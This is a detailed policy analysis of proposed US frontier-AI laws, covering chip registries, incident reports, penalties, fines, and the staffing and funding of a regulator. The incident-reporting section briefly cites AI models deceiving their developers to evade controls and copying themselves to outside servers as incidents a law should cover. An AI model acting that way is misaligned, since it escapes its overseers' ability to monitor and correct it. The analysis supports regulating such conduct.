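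Those records depend on customer-identity rules like the ones banks follow. Both bills from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) include such checks, but CAIP says its 2025 data center standards are meant to prevent unauthorized access. To catch unlawful training as well, a statute should require data centers to tell the agency when a customer buys enough computing time to train a covered model.

The Romney bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 5616, is more precise about hardware. It defines the chips it covers by their export-control categories. Anyone who owns a data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would have to report their name and the data center's location.

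That threshold is too high to catch many violations. If each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a site needs 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. With chips sustaining 40 percent of that maximum, the site could train a model requiring 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The owner of a site with 50,000 chips would have nothing to report and could train the same model in 58 days.

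S. 5616 would also make chip sellers and cloud companies collect foreign customers' names, internet addresses and ownership details, and find out where those customers will use the product. The bill treats any company organized under US law as American, so a foreign group could avoid these checks by setting up a company in Delaware. The checks also would not apply to American developers, even those breaking the law.

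The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would not create a chip registry. Large developers would file a yearly statement with their names, offices, main owners and contact details, but the statement wouldn't have to list their data centers or planned training runs. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had proposed that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau keep a registry of every large collection of advanced chips in the United States. Adding one to the House bill would give officials a record to compare with what developers report.

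A domestic registry also misses chips that leave the country illegally. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that enough chips have probably been smuggled to significantly undermine American controls on China. Legal confusion adds to the problem. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies need a license to sell high-end AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) infers that American firms may have made such sales for over a year.

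Researchers have asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require notice of advanced chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Notices would help if the records tracked each chip through later sales and someone occasionally checked the chips' locations against the records.

### Training on many sites or with fewer chips

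Jules Robins, a reader whose comments on CAIP's 2024 bill Mowshowitz published, saw a gap in any system that looks for large collections of chips. Citing a recent Google paper, he thought a developer might train a frontier model on scattered computers, much as volunteers' home machines were once used to search for alien radio signals. In 2024, Mowshowitz expected this to be inefficient and hard to scale to dangerous models for some time.

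In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works alone for many steps before sharing its changes. For a model with 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, one full exchange is 800 gigabytes, which takes about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Exchanging every few seconds would be impossible, but exchanging every six hours would use only 3 percent of the time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more compute to get an equally good model.

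A developer willing to accept that drawback could easily avoid the data center rule in S. 5616, which counts only machines in the same place. Three sites with 40,000 chips each would all fall below the threshold, though together they could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about 24 days if they lost no efficiency. A statute should count all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are. If the company rents from three cloud providers, all three have to report to the same office for anyone to notice the total.

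Training with less compute is harder to police because the developer may not need to hide anything. The Aurora optimizer that Clark described in 2026 raised a small model's exam score without changing its compute count. If similar gains hold for large models, a developer could build a dangerous system on a cluster too small to fall under any registry. Lowering the registry's threshold would help for a while but also bring in many ordinary data centers.

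Running a model unlawfully takes far less hardware than training one. Schneier, a security writer, notes that leading Chinese labs such as Z.ai are finding ways to make frontier-class models smaller and cheaper to run. If a model's weights take up 400 gigabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, one server with eight chips can hold the model, whether it is a stolen copy or one that officials have ordered a company to stop using. Officials could not use a registry to pick out that server from the thousands like it.

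Hardware monitoring is worth having for the largest training runs, because their chips cost billions of dollars and are hard to conceal. For smaller runs and illegal copies, the agency will mostly depend on what people tell it.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

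The federal deadline of 72 hours is shorter than the 15 days California's SB 53 allowed when an Assembly committee analyzed it. If thieves copied a model's weights, the shorter deadline could give investigators 12 more days to trace them before evidence was lost.

The federal deadline starts running only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company that finds strange activity in its logs can delay the deadline by not investigating. A drafter could instead start it when a reasonably careful company would have known about the incident. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so the agency would need to give examples, such as a model that copies itself to an outside server.

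Employees may know about a violation long before the company admits it. CAIP's 2024 bill would protect whistleblowers, a provision Mowshowitz thought was obviously right. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July FRONTIER Act has none.

An employee could still use the confidential channel that the July bill creates for members of the public. But that channel is for critical safety incidents, and an engineer might need to report something else, such as managers skipping a required test. The Under Secretary has to review developers' reports but is free to ignore those from the public. The bill also doesn't stop a company from firing an employee it suspects of reporting.

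The Cato Institute worries about the opposite problem, that a disgruntled employee will make an accusation to avoid a layoff. It considered the June draft harder to abuse than state proposals because the draft's protections were narrower. A statute can limit abuse by protecting only people who reasonably believe what they report, and by letting a company dismiss someone if it can show it would have done so without the report. The statute should also cover contractors, as SB 53 did, since outside testers may see problems that permanent staff don't.

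Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an engineer to report a violation if the engineer has $5 million in shares that would lose value if the company got into trouble. A reward of 10 percent of a $30 million fine would be $3 million, less than the engineer might lose. A higher percentage would bring in more reports, but also more weak ones from people hoping to be paid.

### Controls on publishing research

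The Gladstone plan would control the publication of some research that makes AI more capable, partly because much of this work happens outside the major labs. It gives three examples:

- **FlashAttention** rearranges a central calculation in language models so that chips spend less time moving data in and out of slow memory.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate scoring model that earlier methods needed.
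- **AutoGPT** is a free program that lets a language model give itself a series of tasks and work through them toward a goal.

The proposal follows from the plan's breakout timeline, which gets shorter whenever somebody publishes a way to train with less compute. AutoGPT is dangerous in a different way, because it can make a model more capable after training, when limits on training compute no longer help.

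The examples support Mowshowitz's view that these controls go too far. DPO can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests as well as to be more useful, so a ban on publishing such methods would slow safety research too. FlashAttention saves money for every university and small company that uses it. Researchers abroad can discover and publish the same ideas, and an American law wouldn't bind them. Restricting what scientists may publish also invites a First Amendment challenge.

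Weights are easier to restrict than ideas because they are specific files that the developer controls until it publishes them. Even so, The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* reports that the Harris brothers expected the industry to dislike their recommended ban on publishing powerful models' weights.

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reviewed whether to restrict the publication of model weights and found too little evidence of added risk to justify it. That finding doesn't show that every later model is safe to publish. NTIA recommended that the government build its ability to gather evidence and keep the option of restricting some future models.

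Gladstone's case for controlling research papers is much weaker. If a drafter wants some control, the least harmful version would apply only to licensed developers and only to techniques with a clear, direct link to a catastrophic capability. It would not cover general efficiency gains, though these shorten the breakout timeline the most.

### Criminal penalties

CAIP's 2024 bill has the harshest criminal penalties of the proposals. Mowshowitz lists five felonies, with prison terms of 10 to 25 years:

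- ignoring an emergency order
- training a model after the agency has refused a permit
- knowingly breaking a permit's conditions
- knowingly making false statements in an application
- fraudulently promising safety precautions

Mowshowitz guessed that these terms were acceptable, because prosecutors would generally have to prove that defendants acted knowingly. He accepted that a junior engineer who ignored a permit condition might not deserve ten years.

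Misdemeanors would bring six months to a year in prison, plus fines. They include using or improving a frontier model without a permit, submitting a knowingly misleading application, and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid regulation. Mowshowitz thought the last should be a felony because it amounts to lying to the agency. Robins also thought some penalties were too light for violations that could be decisive.

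The bill punishes training a model without applying for a permit much less than training one after being refused. The maximum sentence for the first is one year, and the minimum for the second is 10 years. Suppose an executive will train a model whatever the agency decides, and that the chance of refusal is 50 percent and the chance of conviction for unlawful training is 20 percent. If the executive applies, the expected sentence is at least 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 years, or one year. If the executive never applies, it is at most 0.2 × 1 year, or about ten weeks. The difference is probably larger in practice, because the agency would know to watch a developer it had refused.

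S. 5616 has a similar flaw. Knowingly deploying a model after the Under Secretary has prohibited it would be punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the Under Secretary starts a review only after receiving the developer's notice. A developer that sends no notice may never receive a prohibition, so it would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day but not the prison term.

The solution is to punish developers who knowingly fail to apply for a license as severely as those who go ahead after being refused one. Lesser penalties could remain for customers who use an unlicensed model and for developers who honestly misread the threshold. An unsure developer could ask the agency for a written ruling and rely on it.

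The Gladstone plan would also make serious violations crimes, including ignoring an emergency order or breaching the conditions of a license. Those conditions range from vital safeguards to paperwork, so a statute should list which breaches can lead to prison. The plan would have Congress determine who is culpable at every level of the AI supply chain, and those held culpable could include a cloud company that knowingly rented chips for an illegal training run.

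### Civil liability

CAIP's 2024 bill would legally require developers to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and would let private victims and the government sue. It also includes strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts could award punitive damages on top of the victim's losses. Under joint and several liability, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, even if the others were bankrupt.

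Under the bill, developers couldn't argue in their defense that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. But the bill makes an exception for "bona fide error", an honest mistake. A developer would surely claim this exception for misalignment that no one predicted, so the bill has to specify how the two rules interact. Mowshowitz supported civil liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far.

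Gladstone's more specific duty of care would require developers to prevent accidental harm, keep their models from breaking into other people's systems, protect the weights, and guard against unauthorized use. A developer that volunteered for the stricter Tier 3 rules (see the section on thresholds) would get some protection from liability.

If Tier 3 removed all liability, a company would have no financial reason to fix a danger the rules had missed, but few companies would volunteer if it removed very little. One compromise is to spare compliant developers punitive damages and strict liability but still let victims sue for negligence.

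The FRONTIER Act would not give victims a new right to sue a developer. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would probably survive.

### When a fine changes a company's decision

The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on civil penalties. Breaking its reporting, audit or assessment rules could cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The maximum for breaching an emergency order is $10 million a day. Willful breaches of an order can also bring up to ten years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million.

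A large developer that operated without a current registration would pay only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The registration requirement is in the same section as the reporting rules, so prosecutors might argue that the $1 million maximum applies too, but a court could decide that the specific penalty replaces the general one. The bill should specify whether both apply.

The US attorney general could sue to collect the ordinary penalties, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. State enforcement is a useful safeguard if the federal government is reluctant to act against a favored company. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order.

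The ordinary maximum penalty for one 30-day violation is $30 million. The first two rows of the table use the minimum revenues for large and very large developers, and the third uses a hypothetical company.

| Developer's revenue | Revenue in 30 days | Fine as a share of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million over 36 months | $1.4 million | About 2,200% |
| $5 billion over 36 months | $137 million | 22% |
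| $50 billion a year | $4.1 billion | 0.7% |

The fine doesn't necessarily ruin the smallest large developer, because that company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI and may have plenty of investors' money left. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine is a minor business expense.

Suppose the company can either release a model today without the required risk report or spend 30 days preparing one. Releasing early would bring in an extra $500 million in profit. Even if it paid the full $30 million fine, it would gain $470 million. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the expected fine is $15 million, which would deter only a company that stood to gain less than that. Prosecutors might find several violations, but they would need 17, each lasting the full 30 days, to take away all the extra profit.

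Personal liability can deter executives when a fine on the company doesn't. If an early release would increase the value of an executive's shares by $2 million, even a small chance of prison would probably outweigh the gain. But the FRONTIER Act reserves prison for willful breaches of emergency orders, so this executive wouldn't face it. Prison is also a poor deterrent against mistakes that many employees contribute to. If engineers fear prosecution for honest errors, they may stop writing down their concerns, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

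Losing permission to operate is the most expensive penalty for the company. If the model brings in 60 percent of the company's revenue, a 30-day suspension costs about $2.5 billion, five times the profit from releasing early. The agencies that CAIP and Gladstone propose could threaten a suspension because they would issue permits. The FRONTIER Act has no permit to withdraw, although the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance. A suspension also hurts customers, so a company whose model runs in thousands of hospitals may count on officials not to impose one. Delaying the company's next release would hurt customers less.

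A statute could also tie the fine to the profit from the violation. If the agency catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than twice the profit to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. A maximum of three times the profit would allow a fine of up to $1.5 billion in this case, for an expected cost of $750 million, so the company would do better to wait the 30 days and write the report.

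## Placing, staffing and funding the agency

The agency would need staff to test models, read incident reports, inspect data centers and review permit applications. Under CAIP's 2024 bill, a staff shortage would delay safe models waiting for approval. The FRONTIER Act lets developers release models without approval, so a shortage would mean less scrutiny of dangerous ones.

### The locations on offer

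CAIP's 2024 bill would create a separate agency. According to Mowshowitz, the president would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Harris and colleagues also propose a new agency in the Gladstone plan. Mitt Romney's U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616, would instead put an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience.

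The FRONTIER Act would also put an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, but the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint that official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The June draft of the Great American AI Act relied on CAISI, currently a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, dated 2 June 2026, would also build on CAISI. Congress would make the center permanent, and its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. ARI would accept one body or several.

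| Proposal | Location | Who picks the head | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP 2024 | New agency | The president, with Senate approval | Application fees, amounts left open |
| CAIP 2025 | New federal office | Open in CAIP's announcement | Separate cost estimate |
| Gladstone | New agency | Open in the plan's summary | No figure in the plan's summary |
| S. 5616 | Commerce | The president, with Senate approval | $50 million authorized |
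| June draft | CAISI, in Commerce | The Commerce Secretary | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | The Commerce Secretary | No authorization, and very limited fees |
| OpenAI | CAISI, reporting to a Cabinet-level official | Open | "Sufficient funding", no figure |
| ARI | One body or several | Open | "Dedicated funding", no figure |

### A new agency or an existing department

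Mowshowitz asked someone with a record of getting things done in politics, outside AI, to read CAIP's 2024 bill. The reader found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one could better handle the logistics, enforcement and startup work.

A new agency needs lawyers, a payroll system, secure computers and staff with security clearances before it can issue its first permit. The Commerce Department already has them. It also has the bureau that controls chip exports and a center that tests frontier models. Suppose a new agency takes two years to open and an office in Commerce takes one. If ten developers each release three models a year, they would release 30 more models without a regulator's review during the extra year.

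Recent experience makes a slow start harder to accept. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the White House hastily assembled a task force in 2026 after the release of two models with much stronger hacking abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It adds that weeks after the release, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos.

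Mowshowitz took the objection seriously but considered the question open. A new agency could develop its own culture, move quickly and attract top talent, whereas an office in an old department has to work with that department's habits.

A distinct culture can also be a drawback. Neil Chilson said the bill aimed to create a "government jobs program for doomers". That is unfair to the bill as a whole, but an agency that recruits mostly people who expect a catastrophe could become too reluctant to approve anything.

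The Commerce Department has the opposite bias, because it exists partly to promote American business. IFP says CAISI's current tasks include helping American companies succeed and getting other countries to adopt American standards. Officials with those tasks may hesitate to block an American company's most valuable product.

Turning CAISI into a regulator could also reduce the information it receives. Developers currently let it test their models voluntarily. If the same testers could start a case that ended in a fine, developers' lawyers would probably advise sharing less. S. 5616 avoids some of this problem by having a new office regulate, while the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, could offer developers technical help. But the two offices would compete for the same few experts. One testing staff could support both regulation and technical help if a separate office made the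 enforcement decisions.

ARI's version with several bodies would use expertise where it already exists. Commerce might lead, for example, with help from other departments. Even a single agency would probably share some work. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for weapons risks with the Energy or Homeland Security departments. S. 5616 would require eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, to lend the new office at least one employee each for at least a year. A one-year loan is short for work this technical. If a biologist needs three months to learn to test a model, the office gets nine months of useful work before it has to train a replacement.

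Splitting the functions also risks contradictory answers. If the Energy Department is satisfied with a model and Homeland Security isn't, the developer needs to know whose view counts. Any statute that divides the work should name one official to make the final decision.

The agency's location can affect a bill's route through Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee, so opponents can try to stop it in either one.

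### Building on CAISI

OpenAI's plan sensibly starts by having Congress give CAISI money, hiring powers and access to classified computers. Once the center had enough expertise, the law would require developers of the most capable models to submit them for evaluation before release. Any further duties would be added gradually, each with the staff and funding to carry it out. The center could also give grants to outside assessors so it wouldn't have to do all the testing itself.

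The blueprint doesn't require anyone to decide when CAISI is ready. It sets no date and no test of sufficient capacity, so a Congress that kept the center small would also keep the evaluations voluntary. Even after evaluations became mandatory, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware. The evaluators couldn't block a release in any case. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI would evaluate, would lose very little if the center were understaffed. A drafter could keep the phases but start mandatory evaluations on a fixed date, such as two years after enactment, unless Congress voted to postpone them.

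CAISI is also a weaker foundation than it was when OpenAI published the plan. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

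The political reader's advice therefore depends on the condition of the existing office, CAISI. It has useful relationships and test methods, but a drafter who builds on it in 2026 also inherits an empty director's post. Reporting to a Cabinet official, as OpenAI proposes, would give the director more influence within the government, but it would not protect the testers from political pressure, since Cabinet officials answer to the president. A requirement to publish every evaluation, with dangerous details redacted, would protect them better because outsiders could see when the results stopped appearing.

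A separate bill would at least make the center harder to abolish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the committee advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law and authorize funding for it. The bill, H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026), calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and gives the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish it. S. 5616 allows 180 days for its new office, and the shorter period in H.R. 9363 is realistic only because the center already exists.

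Expiry dates also threaten a young office. The Cato Institute notes that the June draft's provisions establishing CAISI had a sunset clause, so they would lapse unless Congress renewed them. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless renewed. A sunset forces Congress to check whether the agency works, but a short one makes recruitment harder, because an engineer may not leave a secure job for an office that could close in three years.

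### The one-line office in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would assign almost all of its work to an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the private verifiers, review incident reports, adjust the thresholds and advise on emergency orders. Yet the bill creates the post in one sentence of its definitions section. It has no section setting up an office, and it does not authorize any money or grant special power to hire experts. The only fees it allows would cover the cost of handling large developers' disclosure statements.

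The drafting history suggests an oversight. When the July bill gave the duties of CAISI's director to an under secretary, it left out the June draft's budget and hiring powers. Like the draft, it let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint the official, although the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

The bill's deadlines make the omission more serious. The bill allows 180 days for the three sets of rules. Suppose the Commerce Secretary takes 45 of those days to find and vet a candidate for Under Secretary, and the new Under Secretary takes another 60 to hire a few lawyers and engineers. That leaves 75 days. If the public gets 30 days to comment, the staff have 45 days to draft all three sets, read the comments and write the final versions.

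Senate confirmation would take longer still, but it would let senators ask about conflicts of interest before the official gained power over the industry. A statute could get both advantages by letting the Commerce Secretary name an acting head for up to a year while the president's nominee waited for a vote. (The president's power to remove the head is a constitutional question for the next section.)

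The other omissions are easy to fix, because a drafter can copy the June draft's section on CAISI and change the names. The regulator's duties in Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act will attract most attention, but anyone judging the full texts should check just as closely for a budget and hiring powers.

### Pay and hiring

Under CAIP's 2024 bill, the agency could hire faster than federal rules normally allow and pay up to 150 percent of base pay for many posts. Mowshowitz thought it would need these powers to staff itself well. IFP assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. If that whole amount counts as base pay, CAIP's limit would be $292,800. A senior researcher at a frontier lab may earn several times as much, so the agency would still depend on people who wanted the work for reasons other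 than pay.

S. 5616 would let its Under Secretary hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil service rules. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the June draft includes a similar power to pay critical technical experts above the federal scale. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. OpenAI prefers those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department's semiconductor program.

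Letting the agency dismiss staff freely is riskier than letting it pay them more. The agency could quickly replace an engineer who can't do the job, but an official could also dismiss a tester for finding a problem in a favored company's model. A drafter could copy the pay provisions from S. 5616 and keep the ordinary protections against dismissal.

ARI would model its oversight team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, with examiners who watch the same company continuously instead of visiting once a year. They would learn how the company makes decisions and notice if a safety team lost half its staff. Because they might also adopt the company's way of seeing things, ARI would rotate the examination teams and restrict examiners' moves to and from the developers they examine.

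ARI gives no headcount. As a rough illustration, suppose the agency assigned a standing team of eight to each of five developers, and had six specialists in each of ARI's five risk areas test all the companies' models. That makes 70 people. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, they would cost about $24.5 million a year.

### Who may work there

CAIP's 2024 bill has strict conflict-of-interest rules. Senior staff couldn't own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years. After leaving the agency, they couldn't lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Mowshowitz worries about officials moving between the agency and the industry, but he also worries that these rules are too harsh.

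Two of the terms need definitions. The bill should specify whether a broad index fund counts, since such a fund owns shares in Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. "Reasonable compensation" is even less clear. A researcher can't accept a government job if an official will decide only later whether a $900,000 salary is reasonable.

The three-year rule also conflicts with OpenAI's idea of "tours of duty", in which experienced AI researchers would work briefly in government. A researcher who left a lab in January 2027 couldn't take a senior post at CAIP's agency until January 2030. By then, much of what the researcher knew about frontier training would be out of date. But OpenAI's plan could mean that former OpenAI employees evaluate the company's models, possibly just before they return to work there.

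A narrower rule would let a recent employee join the agency but not work on the former employer's models. If there were ten developers of equal size, that employee could still handle nine-tenths of the cases. The rule works less well for the agency's head, whose decisions affect the former employer and all its competitors, so CAIP's longer ban makes more sense for that post.

The bill also includes a deputy administrator for the public interest. Jules Robins feared that confidentiality rules could stop this deputy from acting. If the deputy thought the head had approved a dangerous model, but the evidence was a company's secret test results, the deputy couldn't make the case publicly without breaking the law. Letting the deputy show confidential evidence to a judge or selected members of Congress would solve that problem without publishing the company's secrets.

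### How many judges the permits would need

CAIP's 2024 bill would have three-judge panels decide permit applications within 60 days. The number of judges this might take depends on the caseload. In an invented example, ten developers each produce three models a year and each model needs all four permits, so the agency receives 120 applications a year (10 × 3 × 4).

If a panel handles one application at a time and takes the full 60 days on each, it decides about six a year, and the agency needs 20 panels, or 60 judges. If each panel handles three at once, it decides about 18 a year, so seven panels, or 21 judges, are enough. The table changes one assumption at a time.

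| Case | Applications a year | Judges, one application at a time | Judges, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 120 | 60 | 21 |
| Five developers instead of ten | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Reviews take 30 days | 120 | 30 | 12 |
| A third of applicants resubmit once | 160 | 81 | 27 |
| One permit per model, as in CAIP's 2025 bill | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Monthly updates, each with its own deployment permit | 450 | 225 | 75 |

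The agency's staffing needs depend most on how the law defines a substantial change to a model. If every monthly update requires a new deployment permit, the agency will need almost four times as many judges. A badly worded definition could create an unmanageable backlog even if Congress funds the agency generously.

Giving each panel more cases reduces the number of judges the agency needs, but not the amount of testing. Under the starting assumptions, about 20 applications are pending at any time, however the agency arranges its panels. If each one needs five technical evaluators, the agency must have 100 of them. CAIP's bill would use private evaluators, but they come from the same small group of experts that the agency and the auditors want to hire.

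Applications won't arrive evenly either, because developers often release models within weeks of their rivals. If 40 applications come in during one month, seven panels handling three each can take only 21, and the other 19 have to wait. A drafter could let the agency borrow trained judges from other departments for a few months during busy periods.

If the conflict rules for senior staff also cover judges, they would apply to anyone chosen from the, say, 600 people in the United States who know enough to judge these applications.

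- If 60 percent have worked at a frontier lab in the past three years, 240 remain.
- If half of those own AI-related shares they won't sell, 120 remain.
- If one in five of the rest would accept the salary, the agency can hire 24.

That is just enough for the 21 judges in the easier case, but far short of 60. If a one-year ban excluded only 30 percent of the original group, the agency could hire 42. If better pay raised the share who accept a job from one in five to two in five, it could hire 48 with the three-year ban and 84 with the one-year ban. So an agency that needs 60 judges may have to both relax the ban and raise pay. Simplifying the permits would reduce the need for either change.

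Late decisions would probably be the first sign of a shortage. CAIP's bill requires annual statistics for Congress, and S. 5616 requires a report on the office's challenges within a year of its opening. Both reports should include the number of late decisions and unfilled posts. The S. 5616 report should also count the models the office chose not to review, because the Under Secretary can respond to a shortage by starting fewer reviews.

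### What the work would cost

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorization sets the maximum amount, and a separate appropriations law supplies the money. The June draft's $100 million a year and the $50 million in S. 5616 are authorizations. Even if those bills had passed, appropriators could have provided less.

CAISI has much less than either. IFP puts CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the president asked for $27 million. That is close to the $26 million IFP thinks a "limited" CAISI needs to run basic tests and set basic standards while leaving out many secondary tasks.

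IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring the field and running the tests $13.7 million, sharing the results and working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million would cover management, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

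IFP based these figures on interviews with evaluation groups and on staffing at similar institutions, including Britain's AI Security Institute. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That comparison is much less useful, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country. The $84 million may still be too low, because IFP sets computing at only 8 percent of staff costs and overheads, and tests in which a model works on its own for days could need more.

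A licensing agency would cost more than IFP's estimate, which excludes permit judges and enforcement staff. At $350,000 per person, the 60 judges in the illustration would cost $21 million a year, the 100 evaluators $35 million, and another 50 lawyers, inspectors and investigators $17.5 million. IFP has already counted some of the evaluators' work, so the total would be about $120 million if all of the evaluators overlap with its estimate and almost $160 million if none do.

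The June draft's $100 million would have covered an equipped CAISI and left $16 million for licensing private verifiers, but it would not have covered a full permit system. S. 5616 authorizes a single sum of $50 million without naming a year. At the spending rate IFP recommends for CAISI, that would last about seven months. The office might spend less because developers would run the tests themselves, but it would still have to design the tests and be ready to review the results.

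The other plans contain less detail on budgets and staffing. The Center for AI Policy published a separate cost estimate for its 2025 bill, but neither the bill's web page nor the announcement includes the total. The estimate should cover more than permits, because the center also wants a team of government experts to follow AI trends and inform other agencies. The Gladstone plan's executive summary contains no budget or headcount for FAISA, and OpenAI and ARI don't give a cost for their proposals.

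If Congress provides no extra money, the Commerce Department could draw on existing funds. According to IFP, about 70 percent of NIST's $1.1 billion laboratory account is flexible. Raising CAISI from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of that flexible money, at the expense of other research. The department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could buy computers but is a poor way to pay permanent staff. The FRONTIER Act's new office might not have access to the NIST money, since the bill doesn't place it in NIST.

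IFP also supports a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects with NIST. This could suit a center that only does research. A regulator with such a foundation would be accepting gifts from the companies it investigates, so a drafter should bar contributions from any developer the law covers.

### Charging the developers

Charging fees seems an obvious way to fund the agency, since the companies are rich and the public didn't ask them to build frontier models. CAIP's 2024 bill would charge most permit applicants, with support for small businesses. The June draft would have let CAISI charge both large developers and private verifiers.

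Mowshowitz thinks any application fee large enough to matter is outrageous. The arithmetic supports him if fees must fund the whole agency. A budget of $140 million spread over 120 applications comes to about $1.2 million each. A start-up that spent $7 million on training and needed four permits would pay almost $4.7 million, or two-thirds of its training budget. If a third of applicants were exempt, the rest would pay $1.75 million per application.

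Application fees can also give the agency a financial reason to keep regulating models that no longer need regulation. If it raised the compute threshold and received half as many applications, it would lose half its fee income.

An annual charge based on each developer's AI spending avoids both problems. If the covered companies together spend $100 billion a year, a charge of 0.14 percent raises $140 million. A company that spends $5 billion pays $7 million, while the start-up pays about $10,000. Revenue would still fall if the largest developer cut its spending, so Congress should pay the permanent staff from general funds and use the charge for testing and busy periods.

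The statute also has to let the agency keep the fees it collects, which otherwise normally go to the Treasury. If the agency could carry fees over from one year to the next, the savings could keep its permit office open when Congress fails to pass a budget on time. At such times, agencies without other funds have to stop most of their work. Under CAIP's 2024 bill, developers have to wait for an answer even when it is late, so a 40-day shutdown could turn a 60-day review into a 100-day one.

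## Drafting a law that survives in court

Companies can sue to have even a well-funded agency's rules struck down, and Congress can cancel them through a shortcut that avoids the Senate filibuster. CAIP's 2024 bill has five clauses designed to make both harder. Neil Chilson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the clauses are an attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts". Green-Lowe disputed other parts of Chilson's criticism but didn't defend these clauses, so most of the published defense comes from Mowshowitz.

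### How courts and Congress undo a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a rule if the agency ignored important public comments, gave no reasonable explanation, exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A case can take years, so it matters whether the rule stays in force in the meantime. The Supreme Court has no clear standard for deciding that, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *Halting Administrative Action in the Supreme Court*.

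The litigation over President Trump's tariffs shows how much can depend on whether a court pauses its ruling during an appeal. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. By the time the government lost in the Supreme Court, it had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

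The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to cancel agency rules. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, and a major rule normally can't take effect for at least 60 days. For 60 legislative days, Congress can cancel the rule through a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026). The president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, so Congress seldom cancels a sitting president's own rules this way.

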